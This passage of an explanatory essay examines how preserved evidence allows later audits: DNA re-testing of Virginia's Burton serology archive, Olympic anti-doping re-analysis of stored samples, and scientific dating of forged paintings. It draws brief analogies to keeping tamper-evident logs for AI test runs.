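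Using 8% as the error rate assumes that all 195 convictions without a result were correct. There is no particular reason to believe this, since a degraded swab is not evidence of guilt. Using 15% leaves those convictions out, which assumes that wrongful convictions were as common among them as among the rest. This would be reasonable if tests failed purely by chance. But usable results were much more common in sexual assaults than in other homicides, mainly because investigators of sexual assaults had collected swabs from victims or suspects with a standard kit. Similar differences could exist among the sexual assaults themselves. The DNA results alone do not rule out a rate as high as 54%, which would mean that all 195 convictions were wrong, though nobody proposes that figure.

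Some of the 195 might still yield an answer. In some, the file held no sample from the convicted person to compare with the crime scene evidence, and a new sample could settle the matter. Others had too little DNA for the technology of the time. A better test might help with those, but not where the swab never held the attacker's DNA. If an auditor reports only "no result", whoever decides what to test again in ten years won't be able to tell these cases apart.

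Both rates also depend on what it means to exclude someone. If a stain on a victim's clothes had nothing to do with the assault, the absence of the convicted man's DNA would prove little. Roman and colleagues expected this to be rare in sexual assault cases, but they had worked almost entirely from laboratory files, which often contained little information about how a stain related to the crime.

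### What the court files changed

To get that context, Walsh, Hussemann and colleagues (2017) requested records from 56 courthouses for *Estimating the Prevalence of Wrongful Conviction*. Seven courthouses confirmed that the files no longer existed. In all, the researchers found detailed files for 432 convictions, partial files for 131 and no files for 81.

Five researchers independently reviewed 46 convictions in which DNA had excluded the convicted person, then agreed on a classification. In one rape case, the court file showed that a co-defendant had testified that both men took part. The convicted man had confessed to attempted rape, and a urologist had testified that he might have been impotent at the time. Impotence could explain the absence of his DNA, so the researchers no longer counted the result as support for exoneration. They made similar changes in other cases and none in the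 opposite direction. They report 14 changes in the text, but the totals in their table add up only if there were 12.

The new count was 29 convictions out of 231 with a usable result, or 12.6%. The researchers then adjusted for the fact that tests gave usable results less often in older cases and in cases where murder was the most serious conviction. The method, called inverse probability weighting, gives each usable case a weight of 1/p, where p is the estimated chance that a case like it would give a usable result. If only one in four cases of some kind gave a usable result, each usable case would count four times, to represent itself and three others. The adjusted estimate was 11.6% for all 430 sexual assault convictions in the revised data.

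Weighting relies on a weaker assumption than the 15% figure does. It allows unreadable cases to differ from readable ones in age and type of crime, but assumes that among cases of the same age and type, whether the test failed is unrelated to whether the conviction was right. Checking this assumption would require results from the swabs that could not be read.

Walsh and colleagues call their estimate an upper bound because some of the 29 people may be guilty after all. Missing court files also push the estimate upward. Of the 31 convictions of all types that still supported exoneration, seven had no court file to review, and the completed reviews had only reduced the count. But the true rate could still exceed 11.6% if errors were more common among the convictions whose swabs gave no result.

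The researchers also added five early exonerations that had prompted the statewide search and were missing from the 2012 data. They found no sign that other cases had been tested at that stage without leading to an exoneration. But the Crime Commission's history describes 31 tested cases in the 2004 sample, most of which did not lead to one. If those other cases are missing from the data, adding only the exonerations raises the rate. Assuming all five are among the 29, leaving them out would give 24 of 226, or 10.6% before weighting. The difference is small, and the estimate would still be roughly one in ten.

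It is much less certain how far that estimate applies elsewhere. The National Institute of Justice's *Research on DNA's Role in Uncovering Wrongful Convictions* (2012) notes that the data come from one state and one 15-year period, and include only cases in which evidence survived.

### An archive of every case

Burton taped down her samples before anyone knew how a trial would end or whether the defendant would contest the verdict. Laboratory supervisors told Roman and colleagues that cases were assigned to serologists more or less at random, and that no one routinely received the hardest ones. Whether a conviction was in her archive therefore did not depend on whether it was correct. The state also tested the evidence without waiting for claims of innocence, which no other state had done by 2012.

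Most DNA testing after a conviction starts with a prisoner's request. Suppose that courts convict 1,000 people, 80 of whom are innocent. Fifty of the innocent and 50 of the guilty ask for a test, and the state keeps evidence only for those 100. A perfect test would show that half of those 100 convictions were wrong. It would free 50 innocent people, but the other 30 would go undetected because their evidence was not kept. Nobody could calculate the true error rate of 8% from the test results without knowing how likely innocent and guilty prisoners were to ask.

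Walsh and colleagues found that earlier estimates of the wrongful conviction rate ranged from 0.027% to 37.7%. US Supreme Court Justice Antonin Scalia cited the lowest in a 2006 opinion. That estimate multiplied 340 known wrongful convictions by ten, to allow for undiscovered ones, and divided the result by all felony convictions of the period. But nearly all the known errors were in murder or sexual assault cases, where lawyers had looked hardest, while the total included many lesser felonies that hardly anyone had re-examined.

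An AI developer that keeps logs only for disputed test runs would have the same difficulty. It could correct the disputed scores, but it could infer little from their error rate about the scores nobody had questioned. To estimate errors in those scores, it would do far better to keep logs for a random sample of all runs, chosen before anyone knows which will be disputed, even if the sample were small.

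Because cases were assigned randomly, Burton's probably began much like her colleagues', but her own work could have affected how they ended. If her tests were less reliable than other serologists', more of her cases may have led to wrongful convictions, and the Urban Institute's figures would be too high for Virginia as a whole. The researchers did not raise this possibility in either study, but it became harder to ignore in 2023.

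### The review of Burton's own work

Gina Demas, who trained under Burton in the 1970s, had long said that Burton skipped essential controls, pushed her tests beyond their limits and falsified results. She filed an unsuccessful lawsuit that decade. The journalists Tessa Kramer and Sophie Bearman examined Demas's old papers for a podcast, *Admissible*, and found documents that supported her claim of altered results. In one instance, the change meant that the test no longer ruled out the police's suspect, according to Paviour (2023), in *A crime lab scientist's work exonerated 13 people*. Dabbs told the journalists that she had known of problems with Burton's work, but nothing as serious as changed results.

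The state laboratory, the Virginia Department of Forensic Science, listed the accusations in *Podcast Allegations*. One accusation is that, in a case with three co-defendants, Burton did not check that a secretion was human before testing it further, and that she conceded in court that it could have come from a cat.

By then, the state had spent more than a decade on the archive. Its DNA project had tested whether the evidence came from the convicted person. Such testing can expose a wrongful conviction, but it doesn't require anyone to check whether the serologist ran her controls or whether a worksheet supports her reported result. Officials could therefore go through thousands of these files and still regard Burton as a hero. The swabs remain useful whatever she did, because a DNA test of the original material doesn't depend on her conclusions.

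Virginia's Crime Commission is now running two further reviews. The first, which the legislature ordered in 2024, counts Burton's cases and the suspects named in them and tracks what happened to those people. The second is by a panel of seven, including lawyers for both sides, a retired judge and an independent serologist. The panel will examine cases in which Burton testified, or in which the convicted person is still in prison, was executed or has been exonerated. In July 2026, Arrington put the number of these cases at 325, including 124 with someone still in prison. The commission appointed the members that September, according to WMRA's *Virginia State Crime Commission appoints panel to review Mary Jane Burton cases* (2026). The panel has no authority to decide that anyone is innocent (WMRA, 2025).

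In 2024, Shawn Armbrust, who directs the Mid-Atlantic Innocence Project, reviewed the cases of eight executed men and did not find that Burton's work had affected the outcomes. WHRO's *Landmark DNA case is among Virginia executions being examined in review* (2026) describes this as an initial review, and the panel will examine the same cases again.

### What the index missed

Before the panel could begin, the commission's staff had to establish which cases Burton had handled and whom they concerned. They spent about two years checking the laboratory's spreadsheet of its historic files against all 7,545 known Burton files. The Virginia State Crime Commission's *Mary Jane Burton (MJB) Case File Review Status* (2026) reports 5,124 named suspects as of July. The staff had found 933 of them during the review, more than half in files that the laboratory had classified as having no named suspect.

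If the 5,124 includes the 933, as it appears to, a search of the original index would have missed about 18% of the suspects. Checking only the files marked as having a suspect would have missed more than half of the 933, because those suspects' files were marked incorrectly.

In the DNA project, staff had set aside 847 of the 3,051 files with testable evidence because they identified no suspect in them. A second reader might have found a name in some of these files. The 2026 figures don't show how many, but the files would be a sensible place to look for untested evidence.

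The DNA project had already run into a related problem with the label "ineligible", which was created to manage a grant but ended up determining who was told about the evidence. Early on, federal money for testing was restricted to violent felonies, and staff used the label for suspects whose cases appeared to fall outside the rules. A final review found 1,809 people classified this way, 289 of whom had been convicted and were entitled to a notice. By the time the state tried to reach them, 88 had died and it could not locate another 145.

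The laboratory's files also contained little information about court outcomes. In June 2026, the commission still had to verify whether 2,848 of the 5,124 suspects had been convicted, and planned to check with the clerks of individual courts. Writing a case number in each file in the 1970s would have linked it to its court case and taken only a few seconds.

An AI archive can have all these gaps. A developer might store every log but index only the runs that its first error detector flagged, or mark as "not relevant" the runs that fell outside one particular audit. A later auditor who trusted those fields would repeat the earlier check's mistakes. Reading a random sample of the files marked as empty would let the auditor estimate how many the index had misclassified, with much less work than reading all of them.

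### Reading old testimony again

Unlike Virginia's DNA project, the FBI's review of microscopic hair comparison relied on old trial transcripts and laboratory reports. Before DNA tests on hair became routine, FBI examiners compared hairs from crime scenes with those of suspects under a microscope. This method can show that two hairs look alike, but not that they came from the same person. Reviewers checked whether the examiners had respected that limit.

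Examiners often overstated what hair comparisons could show. Some told juries that a hair came from the defendant and nobody else. Others gave probabilities with no scientific basis, or cited the number of hairs they had compared over a career as if it measured the reliability of a match. In April 2015, the FBI announced that at least 90% of the trial transcripts it had analysed contained erroneous statements. Of the 28 examiners the review covered, 26 had made such statements in testimony or reports.

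These figures measure something different from the Urban Institute's estimates. A transcript can show that an examiner claimed too much, but not whose hair it was. The defendant may still have been guilty, and the jury may have had plenty of other evidence. The review covered cases in which hair comparison was part of the evidence against someone, so the 90% does not apply to convictions in general. To learn whether a hair came from the defendant, a laboratory needs the hair, or at least a record detailed enough to test the comparison again.

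A review of this kind can be done even after the physical evidence is gone, because it needs only the testimony or laboratory report and a clear rule about what the method can support. The reviewers could apply that rule to testimony from decades earlier without new laboratory work. When a defendant had pleaded guilty, there was no testimony, so they had only the laboratory report.

An auditor could review AI-generated research in the same two ways. One is to compare a report's conclusions with the stated limits of its method, which requires the report and an account of the method. The other is to check whether the underlying result is true, which may require the data, the code or a new experiment. The comparison usually takes less work and can reveal overstated conclusions throughout a series of reports, though some of those conclusions may still be true.

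### Rules for keeping biological evidence

Virginia's archive survived because of one scientist's habit, which others copied. Roman and colleagues note that most state laws requiring storage of biological evidence were passed after DNA testing arrived, so many states have probably kept little from earlier cases.

Current rules differ in who has to act. Virginia's 2001 law allows people with felony convictions to ask for biological evidence to be preserved and tested. The main federal rule, which Congress passed in 2004, generally requires the government to preserve biological evidence from a federal case while a defendant is in prison for the offence. It allows earlier destruction in some circumstances, for instance when the defendant has received notice and does not request testing within 180 days.

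Preserving evidence on request can protect a prisoner who has a lawyer and knows the evidence exists. But the resulting archive tends to consist of contested cases, which cannot be used to estimate the error rate in the rest. A rule that requires evidence to be kept while someone is in prison covers more people, but only until their release. Anderson had been on parole for more than three years when Ferrara found the swab, so under such a rule the duty to keep it would already have ended.

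## How does anti-doping prepare for tests that do not yet exist?

Virginia could re-test its old cases only because a serologist habitually taped swabs to her worksheets. The International Olympic Committee (IOC) has deliberately kept the anti-doping samples from every Games since Athens 2004, because it expects laboratories to get better at analysing them. *Analysis of Anti-Doping Rule Violations That Have Impacted Medal Results* (Kolliari-Turner, Lima and colleagues, 2021) found that re-testing had exposed more doping medallists at the summer Games from 1968 to 2012 than the original tests had.

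### From the bottle to a ruling

The athlete pours the urine into two bottles, A and B, and seals them under the supervision of a doping control officer. The laboratory tests the A sample and keeps the B sample closed. If the A sample tests negative, both can go into long-term storage. Since 2020, the International Testing Agency (ITA), which runs the Olympic anti-doping programme for the IOC, has also stored samples from the months before each Games. These may reveal more than samples taken at the Games, because an athlete can stop taking a drug in time to compete without detectable traces.

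The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) sets the rules in its World Anti-Doping Code. Only WADA or the organisation that ordered the original test can order or permit a new analysis of a stored negative sample. WADA can also take samples from a laboratory without notice. It removed samples from the former Moscow laboratory in 2014 and 2019, during its investigations of doping in Russia.

Staff then have to choose which samples to re-test. For London 2012, the ITA considered the risk of doping in each sport and country, findings from investigations and the condition of the sample (ITA, *Re-analysis Program Olympic Games London 2012*, 2022). Each analysis uses up urine, so the IOC preferred to wait for new tests, or until close to the deadline, unless it had a good reason to act sooner (IOC, 2017). It kept the selection plan secret so that athletes could not work out whose samples would not be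 re-tested.

The laboratory applies new methods but old rules. In the London programme, it looked for substances that were already prohibited in 2012.

If the A sample is positive, the athlete can ask the laboratory to open the B sample. The case proceeds as a confirmed violation if the B sample is also positive or if the athlete does not request the second test (ITA, 2026). The athlete can offer an explanation before the Court of Arbitration for Sport makes its ruling. The Code also lets a laboratory split a single bottle, using one part for the first analysis and the other for confirmation, which helps if earlier tests have used up the A sample.

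A substance confirmed in a sample can still have an innocent explanation. Drug Free Sport New Zealand's *Retesting stored samples* (2022) describes a re-test of about 100 samples, one of which came back positive. The athlete had an approved medical exemption for the drug, so there was no violation. Without the exemption, the athlete could have faced a sanction years after giving the sample.

The 2015 Code raised the time limit from eight years to ten. *Prosecuting historic doping* explains that the authorities must notify the athlete, or reasonably attempt to, within ten years of the alleged violation. After that, the athlete has a complete defence, even if the stored sample tests positive.

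### Why old urine gave new results

The body converts a steroid into other molecules, called metabolites, and clears them at different speeds. A laboratory finds only the molecules it tests for, so if it tests only for metabolites that disappear within days, it will pass an athlete whose urine still contains a longer-lasting one.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose the amount of a metabolite halves every h days and starts at n times the smallest amount the laboratory can detect. The laboratory can then detect it for

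h × log₂(n) days.

With invented figures of h = 1 and n = 100, the detection period is 6.6 days. An instrument ten times as sensitive raises n to 1,000 and extends the period to 10 days. Suppose another metabolite of the same steroid starts at only 20 times the original limit but halves every five days. The older instrument could detect it for 21.6 days. An athlete who stopped two weeks before the test would pass both tests for the fast metabolite and fail the test for the slow one. Real bodies clear drugs less regularly, but the model shows why identifying a new molecule can help more than building a more sensitive instrument.

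Chemists identified long-term metabolites of several steroids, including stanozolol and dehydrochloromethyltestosterone (oral turinabol), and more sensitive instruments could measure them at low concentrations. Kolliari-Turner and colleagues counted 142 athletes caught by re-tests of samples from Athens, Beijing and London that laboratories had first reported negative. Steroid metabolites were present in 90% of these athletes' samples, and stanozolol and oral turinabol made up 79% of all the substances detected.

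The first Olympic re-test, six months after Beijing 2008, relied on a different advance. WADA, the pharmaceutical industry and the Lausanne anti-doping laboratory had developed a test for CERA, a new form of the blood-boosting drug EPO. The IOC used it on all the blood serum samples from Beijing, which would have been impossible if the archive had held only urine. Six athletes tested positive, and the IOC lists five sanctions from that round.

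Kolliari-Turner and colleagues recommend storing material such as dried blood spots and blood in a preservative that protects RNA, for use with methods that are not yet fully validated.

### How much re-testing has found

The table combines figures from the IOC and ITA with the Rio sample count in *Institutional initiatives of the International Olympic Committee's anti-doping policies*. The percentages are calculated from those figures.

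| Games | Samples collected | Samples re-analysed | Cases from re-analysis | Cases per re-analysed sample | Cases per collected sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing 2008 | 4,800 | 1,053 | 65 (by November 2017) | 6.2% | 1.4% |
| London 2012 | About 5,000 | 2,727 | 73 (final) | 2.7% | 1.5% |
| Rio 2016 | 4,882 | No final figure | At least 11 positives (by March 2026) | Unknown | 0.2% |

The IOC withdrew 31 medals after the London re-tests and reallocated 46. More medals were reallocated than withdrawn because removing a gold medallist can move the silver medallist up to gold, the bronze medallist to silver and the fourth-placed athlete to bronze.

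Kolliari-Turner and colleagues found that doping violations affected 134 medals at the summer Games from 1968 to 2012. The authorities identified only 26% of these violations at the time of the Games. Another 17% came to light later and concerned events before the Games, and IOC re-tests revealed the remaining 57%. For re-tests that affected medals, the announcement came an average of 6.8 years after the Games.

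The 74% identified late is a share of the violations eventually found, so it does not measure how much doping the original tests missed. It also combines 12 Games, only three of which had samples re-tested, because the IOC had no storage programme before 2004. No athlete tested positive at Moscow 1980, but a later unofficial analysis suggested that about 20% of the athletes tested had probably used testosterone, for which no test existed at the time. Officials also reportedly swapped urine samples there. A better drug test cannot detect doping if the sample is someone else's clean urine, although a DNA test might reveal the swap.

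### Why these rates do not measure doping

The share of re-analysed samples that tested positive fell from 6.2% for Beijing to 2.7% for London. This is more likely because the London programme tested far more samples, and so included more low-risk athletes, than because doping declined.

The London figures support this. By November 2017, the IOC had selected 584 samples for its main programme and handled 44 cases from them, a rate of 7.5%. The finished programme covered 2,727 samples and produced 73 cases, so at most 29 cases came from the other 2,143 samples, a rate of no more than 1.4%. Applying the early rate to all 2,727 samples would have predicted about 205 cases, nearly three times the real total. These comparisons are rough because the IOC counts cases by athlete, and one athlete can provide several samples.

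Dividing by all collected samples gives similar rates for the two Games, but it counts as clean every sample that nobody re-tested. Both calculations also miss athletes whose urine no longer contained any trace of doping. *The impact of sample retention and further analysis on doping behavior* (Westmattelmann, Sprenger and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual share of positive tests at around 0.7% to 1.2%, while most estimates of how many athletes dope fall between 5% and 18%.

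The choice of which samples to re-test also affects comparisons between athletes. *Doping practices in international weightlifting* reports that re-tests of samples from Beijing and London caught 61 weightlifters, 34 of them medallists. The IOC deliberately focused on successful athletes, so these figures do not show that medallists were more likely to dope than lifters who finished tenth.

Targeting makes sense for an agency that wants to catch as many violations as possible with limited urine and money. To estimate how common detectable doping was, the agency would also need to re-test a random sample.

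### Testing the same samples twice

A re-test can also miss doping. In 2012, the international athletics federation, then called the IAAF, re-analysed urine from its 2005 World Championships in Helsinki and found six positives. In April 2015, it began a second re-analysis with newer technology, covering samples from Helsinki and the 2007 championships in Osaka. This produced 32 findings from a further 28 athletes, according to Athletics Africa's *IAAF re-analysis unearths 28 cheats from Helsinki 2005 and Osaka 2007*.

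The figures show that a negative re-test can be as provisional as the original result, but they do not give a miss rate for the 2012 round because the federation did not say how many of the 28 had competed in Helsinki. The longer time limit also mattered, because the old eight-year limit for Helsinki had expired in 2013. Most of the 28 had retired by the time the federation announced the findings.

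A record of a negative result is much more useful if it includes the laboratory's method and the substances that method could detect. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether a new test could detect anything the original one would have missed.

### What happened with the Rio samples

The ITA split the Rio programme into two phases. It started with athletes who were still competing, so that it could finish testing their samples before the 2024 Paris Games, and planned the rest for 2025. This order reduced the harm from waiting, because an undetected violation by an active athlete could affect another set of results. An AI auditor with limited time could likewise start with old results that people still use to make decisions.

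In January 2026, ITA reported seven new positives, bringing the total to ten. They included a sample from the Lithuanian weightlifter Aurimas Didzbalis, who had won bronze (AP, 2026). In March, ITA (2026) announced another, from a weightlifter who had finished fifth. Most of the Rio cases involved steroids, but ITA's *Olympic Games Rio 2016 re-analysis* describes one involving LGD-4033, a muscle-building drug that is not a steroid.

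The yield is far below London's, probably in part because the original tests were better. ITA (2023) noted that the Rio laboratory already had the steroid method that detected most of the London cases. Re-testing in 2025 could benefit only from improvements made after 2016. Less doping or fewer re-tests could also explain the difference, and these explanations are hard to separate without the number of re-analysed samples. Still, the comparison suggests that auditors should schedule a re-audit when methods have improved substantially, not simply when a record reaches a certain age.

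The ten-year limit for Rio expired in the summer of 2026, though cases already under way could continue. On 18 September, the Court of Arbitration for Sport disqualified the Belarusian wrestler Soslan Daurov over a sample from 12 August 2016 that contained a metabolite of oral turinabol, the ITA reported. Daurov had finished 15th, so the ruling changed no medals.

### The rules from 2027

Under WADA's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, laboratories should in principle analyse every sample promptly, but WADA's technical standards may set conditions for storing some samples and possibly analysing them later. Westmattelmann and colleagues describe the earlier rule as requiring immediate analysis of all samples. Storing samples could save urine for a better test, but an athlete who would have failed today's test might keep competing for years. According to WADA's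 *2027 Code & IS Update Process*, a summary of the draft changes, the new testing standard also includes criteria for choosing which samples to store and re-analyse.

The new Code also makes clear that laboratories may use samples to develop detection methods without asking the athletes, if they first remove anything that could identify the athletes. The methods can detect something that was already prohibited when the athlete gave the sample, a substance that WADA is only monitoring, or a substance that helps laboratories interpret their results. Laboratories can then use old samples to help develop tests that they will later run on the rest of the archive.

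For ten years, agencies will also keep the whereabouts information that athletes file so that testers can find them. In a consultation described in WADA's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code and International Standards Implementation Guide*, 32% of respondents had concerns about this, 43% had none and the rest were unsure. WADA kept the proposal because investigators increasingly use such data to detect violations. Other stored data has already led to sanctions without a new urine test. In November 2026, ITA reported a decision against four Russian rowers based on WADA's investigations and data from a laboratory's information system.

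### Does the threat of a later test deter doping?

The ITA and the IOC defend storing samples partly as a deterrent, since an athlete who passes today's test could still be caught in nine years. According to deterrence theory, storage should strengthen deterrence by making punishment more certain, but weaken it by making punishment slower.

Westmattelmann and colleagues simulated this trade-off with artificial athletes who decide whether to dope partly by weighing prize money against the risk of punishment. In each competition, a laboratory tests the top three finishers and seven others chosen at random, and catches 20% of the dopers among them. For stored samples, the detection rate rises to 40% after eight periods. Storing more samples for longer reduced doping in the simulation, although each further increase helped less. But the researchers programmed the athletes to respond to punishment,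 so the result cannot show how strongly real athletes respond to it. They also assumed that the laboratory never accuses a clean athlete.

Evidence from real athletes is less encouraging. In an earlier survey, 146 elite athletes considered re-testing only moderately effective. According to *Perception of the Current Anti-doping Regime*, athletes think it deters half as much as being caught soon after giving the sample. Kolliari-Turner and colleagues point out that re-tests caught 28 medallists from London 2012, even though athletes had known since 2004 that samples were stored and the CERA re-tests had caught two medallists from Beijing.

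That count includes only athletes who were not deterred, because those who decided against doping left no positive samples. Most of the Olympic re-test cases also came in 2016 or later, so athletes at London in 2012 had seen few people punished this way. Rio would have been a better test of deterrence, but its low count has other possible causes. There is strong evidence that storing samples helps catch dopers, but its effect on how many athletes dope is uncertain.

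### Ten years of provisional results

Some critics object that re-testing turns live sport into "meaningless spectacles", because for up to a decade neither the athletes nor the audience can know who really won. They accept that re-testing can deliver justice, but argue that it cannot give the rightful winner the ceremony or income that should have followed. One athlete received an Olympic gold medal nine years late, from an official in an airport food court. Since 2018, the IOC has offered six ways to receive a reallocated medal, including a ceremony at the next Games. It still reallocates medals only after all appeals have ended.

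The complaint that re-testing makes results provisional is weaker than the complaint that it takes too long. Without stored samples, the wrong athletes would still have won those medals in London, and the results would have looked final only because no one could re-test them. But a correction after 6.8 years helps the athlete who finished fourth much less than a positive test on the day would have, which is a good reason to also spend money on better testing before and during the Games.

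A result becomes final once the time limit passes, even if it is wrong. If a laboratory developed a test in 2027 that could identify a doped medallist from Rio, the athlete would keep the medal unless the authorities had already notified them. The limit gives athletes some certainty and means they don't have to keep medical records indefinitely to defend themselves. An AI developer could set a similar date after which it will not reopen a published score, but anyone still relying on the score would have reason to want the logs kept.

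## How can a painting or a digital file be authenticated decades later?

When an anti-doping laboratory opens a bottle after nine years, it can usually assume that the urine is the athlete's, because an officer watched the athlete seal it. Few paintings have a record like that. An art historian who doubts one has to rely on paperwork, which someone may have forged, and on the paint and canvas. These contain physical traces of their age, some of which the forger did not know about or could not remove.

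Unlike a painting, a text file has no physical traces of its age. A copy contains exactly the same bits as the original, and anyone can edit its creation date. A careless forger might mention software that did not exist at the claimed date, but a careful one would avoid such mistakes. Evidence of when a file existed, and whether anyone has changed it since, has to come from outside the file. Somebody has to create that evidence early, ideally at the same time as the file.

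### Lead that was too young

Han van Meegeren was a Dutch painter who sold his own pictures as the work of Johannes Vermeer and other 17th-century artists. One went to Hermann Göring, and after the Second World War Dutch investigators traced the sale to van Meegeren. Letting the enemy have a Vermeer could count as treason, so he confessed that the picture was his own work, as were several other admired paintings.

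Many people thought van Meegeren was lying to save himself, because the paintings had fooled experts. *The Mysterious Box* (Keisch, 1970) describes how he had prepared for the tests of his day. He scraped the paint off cheap old pictures to get their canvases and tried to use only pigments Vermeer would have used. Old oil paint is very hard to dissolve, so he mixed his paint with a chemical that hardened into Bakelite, an early plastic, when he baked the painting.

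A court-appointed committee found the Bakelite and, in some paintings, traces of a modern cobalt blue. X-rays provided more evidence. In a genuine old painting, the cracks on the surface match those in the X-ray, but the suspect paintings had many more cracks on the surface than the X-rays showed, according to *Counting Vermeer*, from the Netherlands Institute for Art History (RKD). The committee believed the confession, though a few people still thought that at least one of the paintings was a Vermeer.

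In the 1960s, scientists found a way to test the paint that van Meegeren could not have prepared for. It relies on lead white, a pigment that artists have used for over 2,000 years. Lead ore contains a little uranium, which decays through a series of other elements, including radium-226 and then lead-210. In the ore, the radium replaces lead-210 as fast as it decays. Smelting removes most of the radium, but the lead-210 stays in the metal because it behaves chemically like any other lead. The amount of lead-210 above what the remaining radium can sustain then halves every 22 years:

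P − R = (P₀ − R) × 2^(−t/22)

Here P is the lead-210's radioactivity today, P₀ is its radioactivity at smelting, R is the radium's radioactivity, and t is the time since smelting in years. Radium has a half-life of about 1,600 years, so R barely changes over the life of a painting.

Keisch, Feller and colleagues (1967) considered a supposed 17th-century painting with P = 2.0 and R = 0.1, measured in disintegrations per minute per gram of lead. If the lead was 44 years old, the starting value, P₀, would have been 7.7, which is ordinary. If it was 300 years old, P₀ would have been about 24,000. The highest starting values in their samples of known age were around 200, so a painting with these readings must be modern.

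The test cannot give an exact date, because the original uranium content varies greatly between ores and smelters removed very different shares of the radium. It is also better at exposing a fake than at confirming an original. In a second example, P was 1.5 and R was 1.4, which are equal within the measurement error. Keisch and colleagues put the odds that this lead dates from no later than 1900 at more than 100 to 1, but the odds that it dates from no later than the early 19th century at only about 3 to 1.

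Keisch reports that scientists tested several of van Meegeren's paintings, including his best, and found that the lead white in every one was no more than 30 or 40 years old. Van Meegeren had used the right pigment, but no chemical treatment available to him could have removed its lead-210.

A forger who knew about the lead-210 test could pass it by making lead white from an old pipe or roof. Keisch and colleagues measured lead from a 16th-century English pipe and found so little lead-210 that paint made from it would have passed. But the mix of stable lead isotopes varies between mines, and in Dutch lead white it shifted during the 17th century with events such as the English Civil War. The forger would need old lead from the right source, and might not know that anyone would check the stable isotopes.

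The evidence also fades. Lead white from 1937 has about 6% of its excess lead-210 left in 2026 and will have about 0.3% in another century. By then, a new test might find nothing wrong with a van Meegeren, and museums would have to rely on the results from the 1960s.

### Carbon from nuclear tests

The binder in oil paint, the oil that holds the pigment together, can also help date a painting. The oil comes from plants, which absorb carbon dioxide containing traces of the radioactive isotope carbon-14. After the harvest, the carbon-14 halves every 5,730 years. It falls by only about 1.2% in a century, so ordinary radiocarbon dating is poor at distinguishing an 1860s painting from a 1930s copy.

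Nuclear weapons tests in the 1950s and early 1960s nearly doubled the share of carbon-14 in the atmosphere. Oil from a plant that grew in 1965 therefore contains far more carbon-14 than oil from any earlier century. Museums made little use of this difference at first because the early method needed grams of material. Later instruments count the carbon-14 atoms directly instead of waiting for them to decay, so a speck of paint is enough.

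In 2019, Laura Hendriks and colleagues at the Swiss university ETH Zurich published a test of a painting bearing the date 1866. They used one canvas fibre and a paint chip weighing less than 0.2 milligrams, about a hundredth of the sample the lead test needed. The fibre and the paint's binder gave different results, and the excess carbon-14 in the binder showed that someone had painted the picture after 1950 on a reused canvas. A laboratory that tested only the canvas would have found nothing to contradict the date. Lab Manager's *Exposing Modern Forgers* notes that modern forgers often use old materials or paint over older works for this reason.

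Even a well-chosen sample can give a misleading date. *Unexpected presence of 14C in inorganic pigment* warns that synthetic resins from restoration or varnishing can contaminate the binder, and that a canvas may be several years older than the painting on it. Radiocarbon dating is also becoming less useful for detecting new fakes. Carbon dioxide from fossil fuels contains no carbon-14, and by the early 2020s it had brought the atmospheric share back to roughly its level before the nuclear weapons tests. Paint made from this year's linseed oil will not have the excess carbon-14 that exposed the fake dated 1866.

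### A pigment and an invented collection

The German forger Wolfgang Beltracchi specialised in early 20th-century artists, whose materials are easier to obtain. In 2006, a buyer paid €2.88 million at a Cologne auction for *Red Picture with Horses*, supposedly by Heinrich Campendonk and dated 1914. Laboratory tests then found titanium white, which painters could not buy until several years after 1914. Beltracchi later said he had used a tube of zinc white whose label did not mention titanium. *Analytical Investigations of XIX–XX Century Paints* also treats titanium white as a marker for dating the paint on two vehicles in a Frankfurt museum.

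Beltracchi prepared the provenance as carefully as the paint. He chose lost works that catalogues listed without a photograph, so nobody could compare his version with the original. He and his wife Helene claimed the pictures came from her grandfather's collection. She posed as her grandmother for a photograph in front of several of the forgeries, which they printed on old paper. They also put fake labels from Alfred Flechtheim, a well-known dealer of the 1920s, on the backs of the paintings. The art historian Ralph Jentsch, an expert on Flechtheim, recognised the labels as false. A Cologne court convicted the Beltracchis in 2011.

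Provenance can still provide information that laboratory tests cannot. Lead-210 shows that paint is modern, but a sale record led investigators to van Meegeren. However, paperwork is usually physically simpler than a painting, so it can be easier to fake. In the 1980s and 1990s, the British fraudster John Drewe sold fakes by the painter John Myatt and slipped false documents about them into the archives of museums, including the Tate. Researchers who checked a painting against the archives then found Drewe's false documents.

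If a museum had recorded the contents of its archive before Drewe's first visit, in a way he could not alter, it could have identified every document he added. Cryptography can provide such a record for digital files with little computation.

### Hashes, with four records

A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 256-bit hash whether the file is one sentence or a film. Changing a single comma gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. If a trustworthy copy of the old hash survives, anyone can recalculate the hash of the current file and compare the two.

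An archive with millions of files can combine their hashes into one by building a hash tree. Suppose a laboratory wants to protect four records from an AI test: the task, the log, the grader's code and the score. In a toy version, these records have the two-digit hashes 12, 47, 33 and 85. The laboratory combines two hashes by multiplying the first by 3 and the second by 7, adding the results and keeping the last two digits.

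| Combined | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Task and log | 3 × 12 + 7 × 47 = 365 | 65 |
| Grader and score | 3 × 33 + 7 × 85 = 694 | 94 |
| Both pairs | 3 × 65 + 7 × 94 = 853 | 53 |

The final number, 53, is the root of the tree. If the laboratory publishes the root, it can later prove that the grader's code is unchanged without revealing the other three records. It hands over the code, the score's hash (85) and the first pair's result (65). An auditor calculates the hash of the code, gets 33, and repeats the last two calculations to reach 53. If someone has edited the code so that its hash is now 34, the next calculation gives 97 and the root comes out as 74 instead of 53.

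Anyone could cheat this toy version by trying a few numbers. With SHA-256, the tree works the same way but cheating is infeasible. The proofs stay short because each extra level doubles the number of files the tree can hold. In a tree of a million files, proving that one belongs takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

### What a timestamp proves

The root still needs a reliable date. Usually, the archive sends the root to a timestamping authority, which adds the time and signs the result with a secret number called a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The authority receives only the root, so the records can stay confidential.

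Another option is to publish the root where it is hard to change. The company Surety has printed hashes in the classified section of The New York Times since 1995. To backdate a record, a forger would have to replace the newspaper in libraries around the world. Some newer services use public blockchains in a similar way.

A timestamp proves that a record existed by a certain time and has not changed since. The record could be much older than its timestamp, and everything in it could be false. In the thermoelectric project, a timestamp would have proved that nobody had altered the stored values, even though some of them were wrong from the start. This would still help an auditor by ruling out later tampering as the cause of the error.

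### Renewing the evidence before it expires

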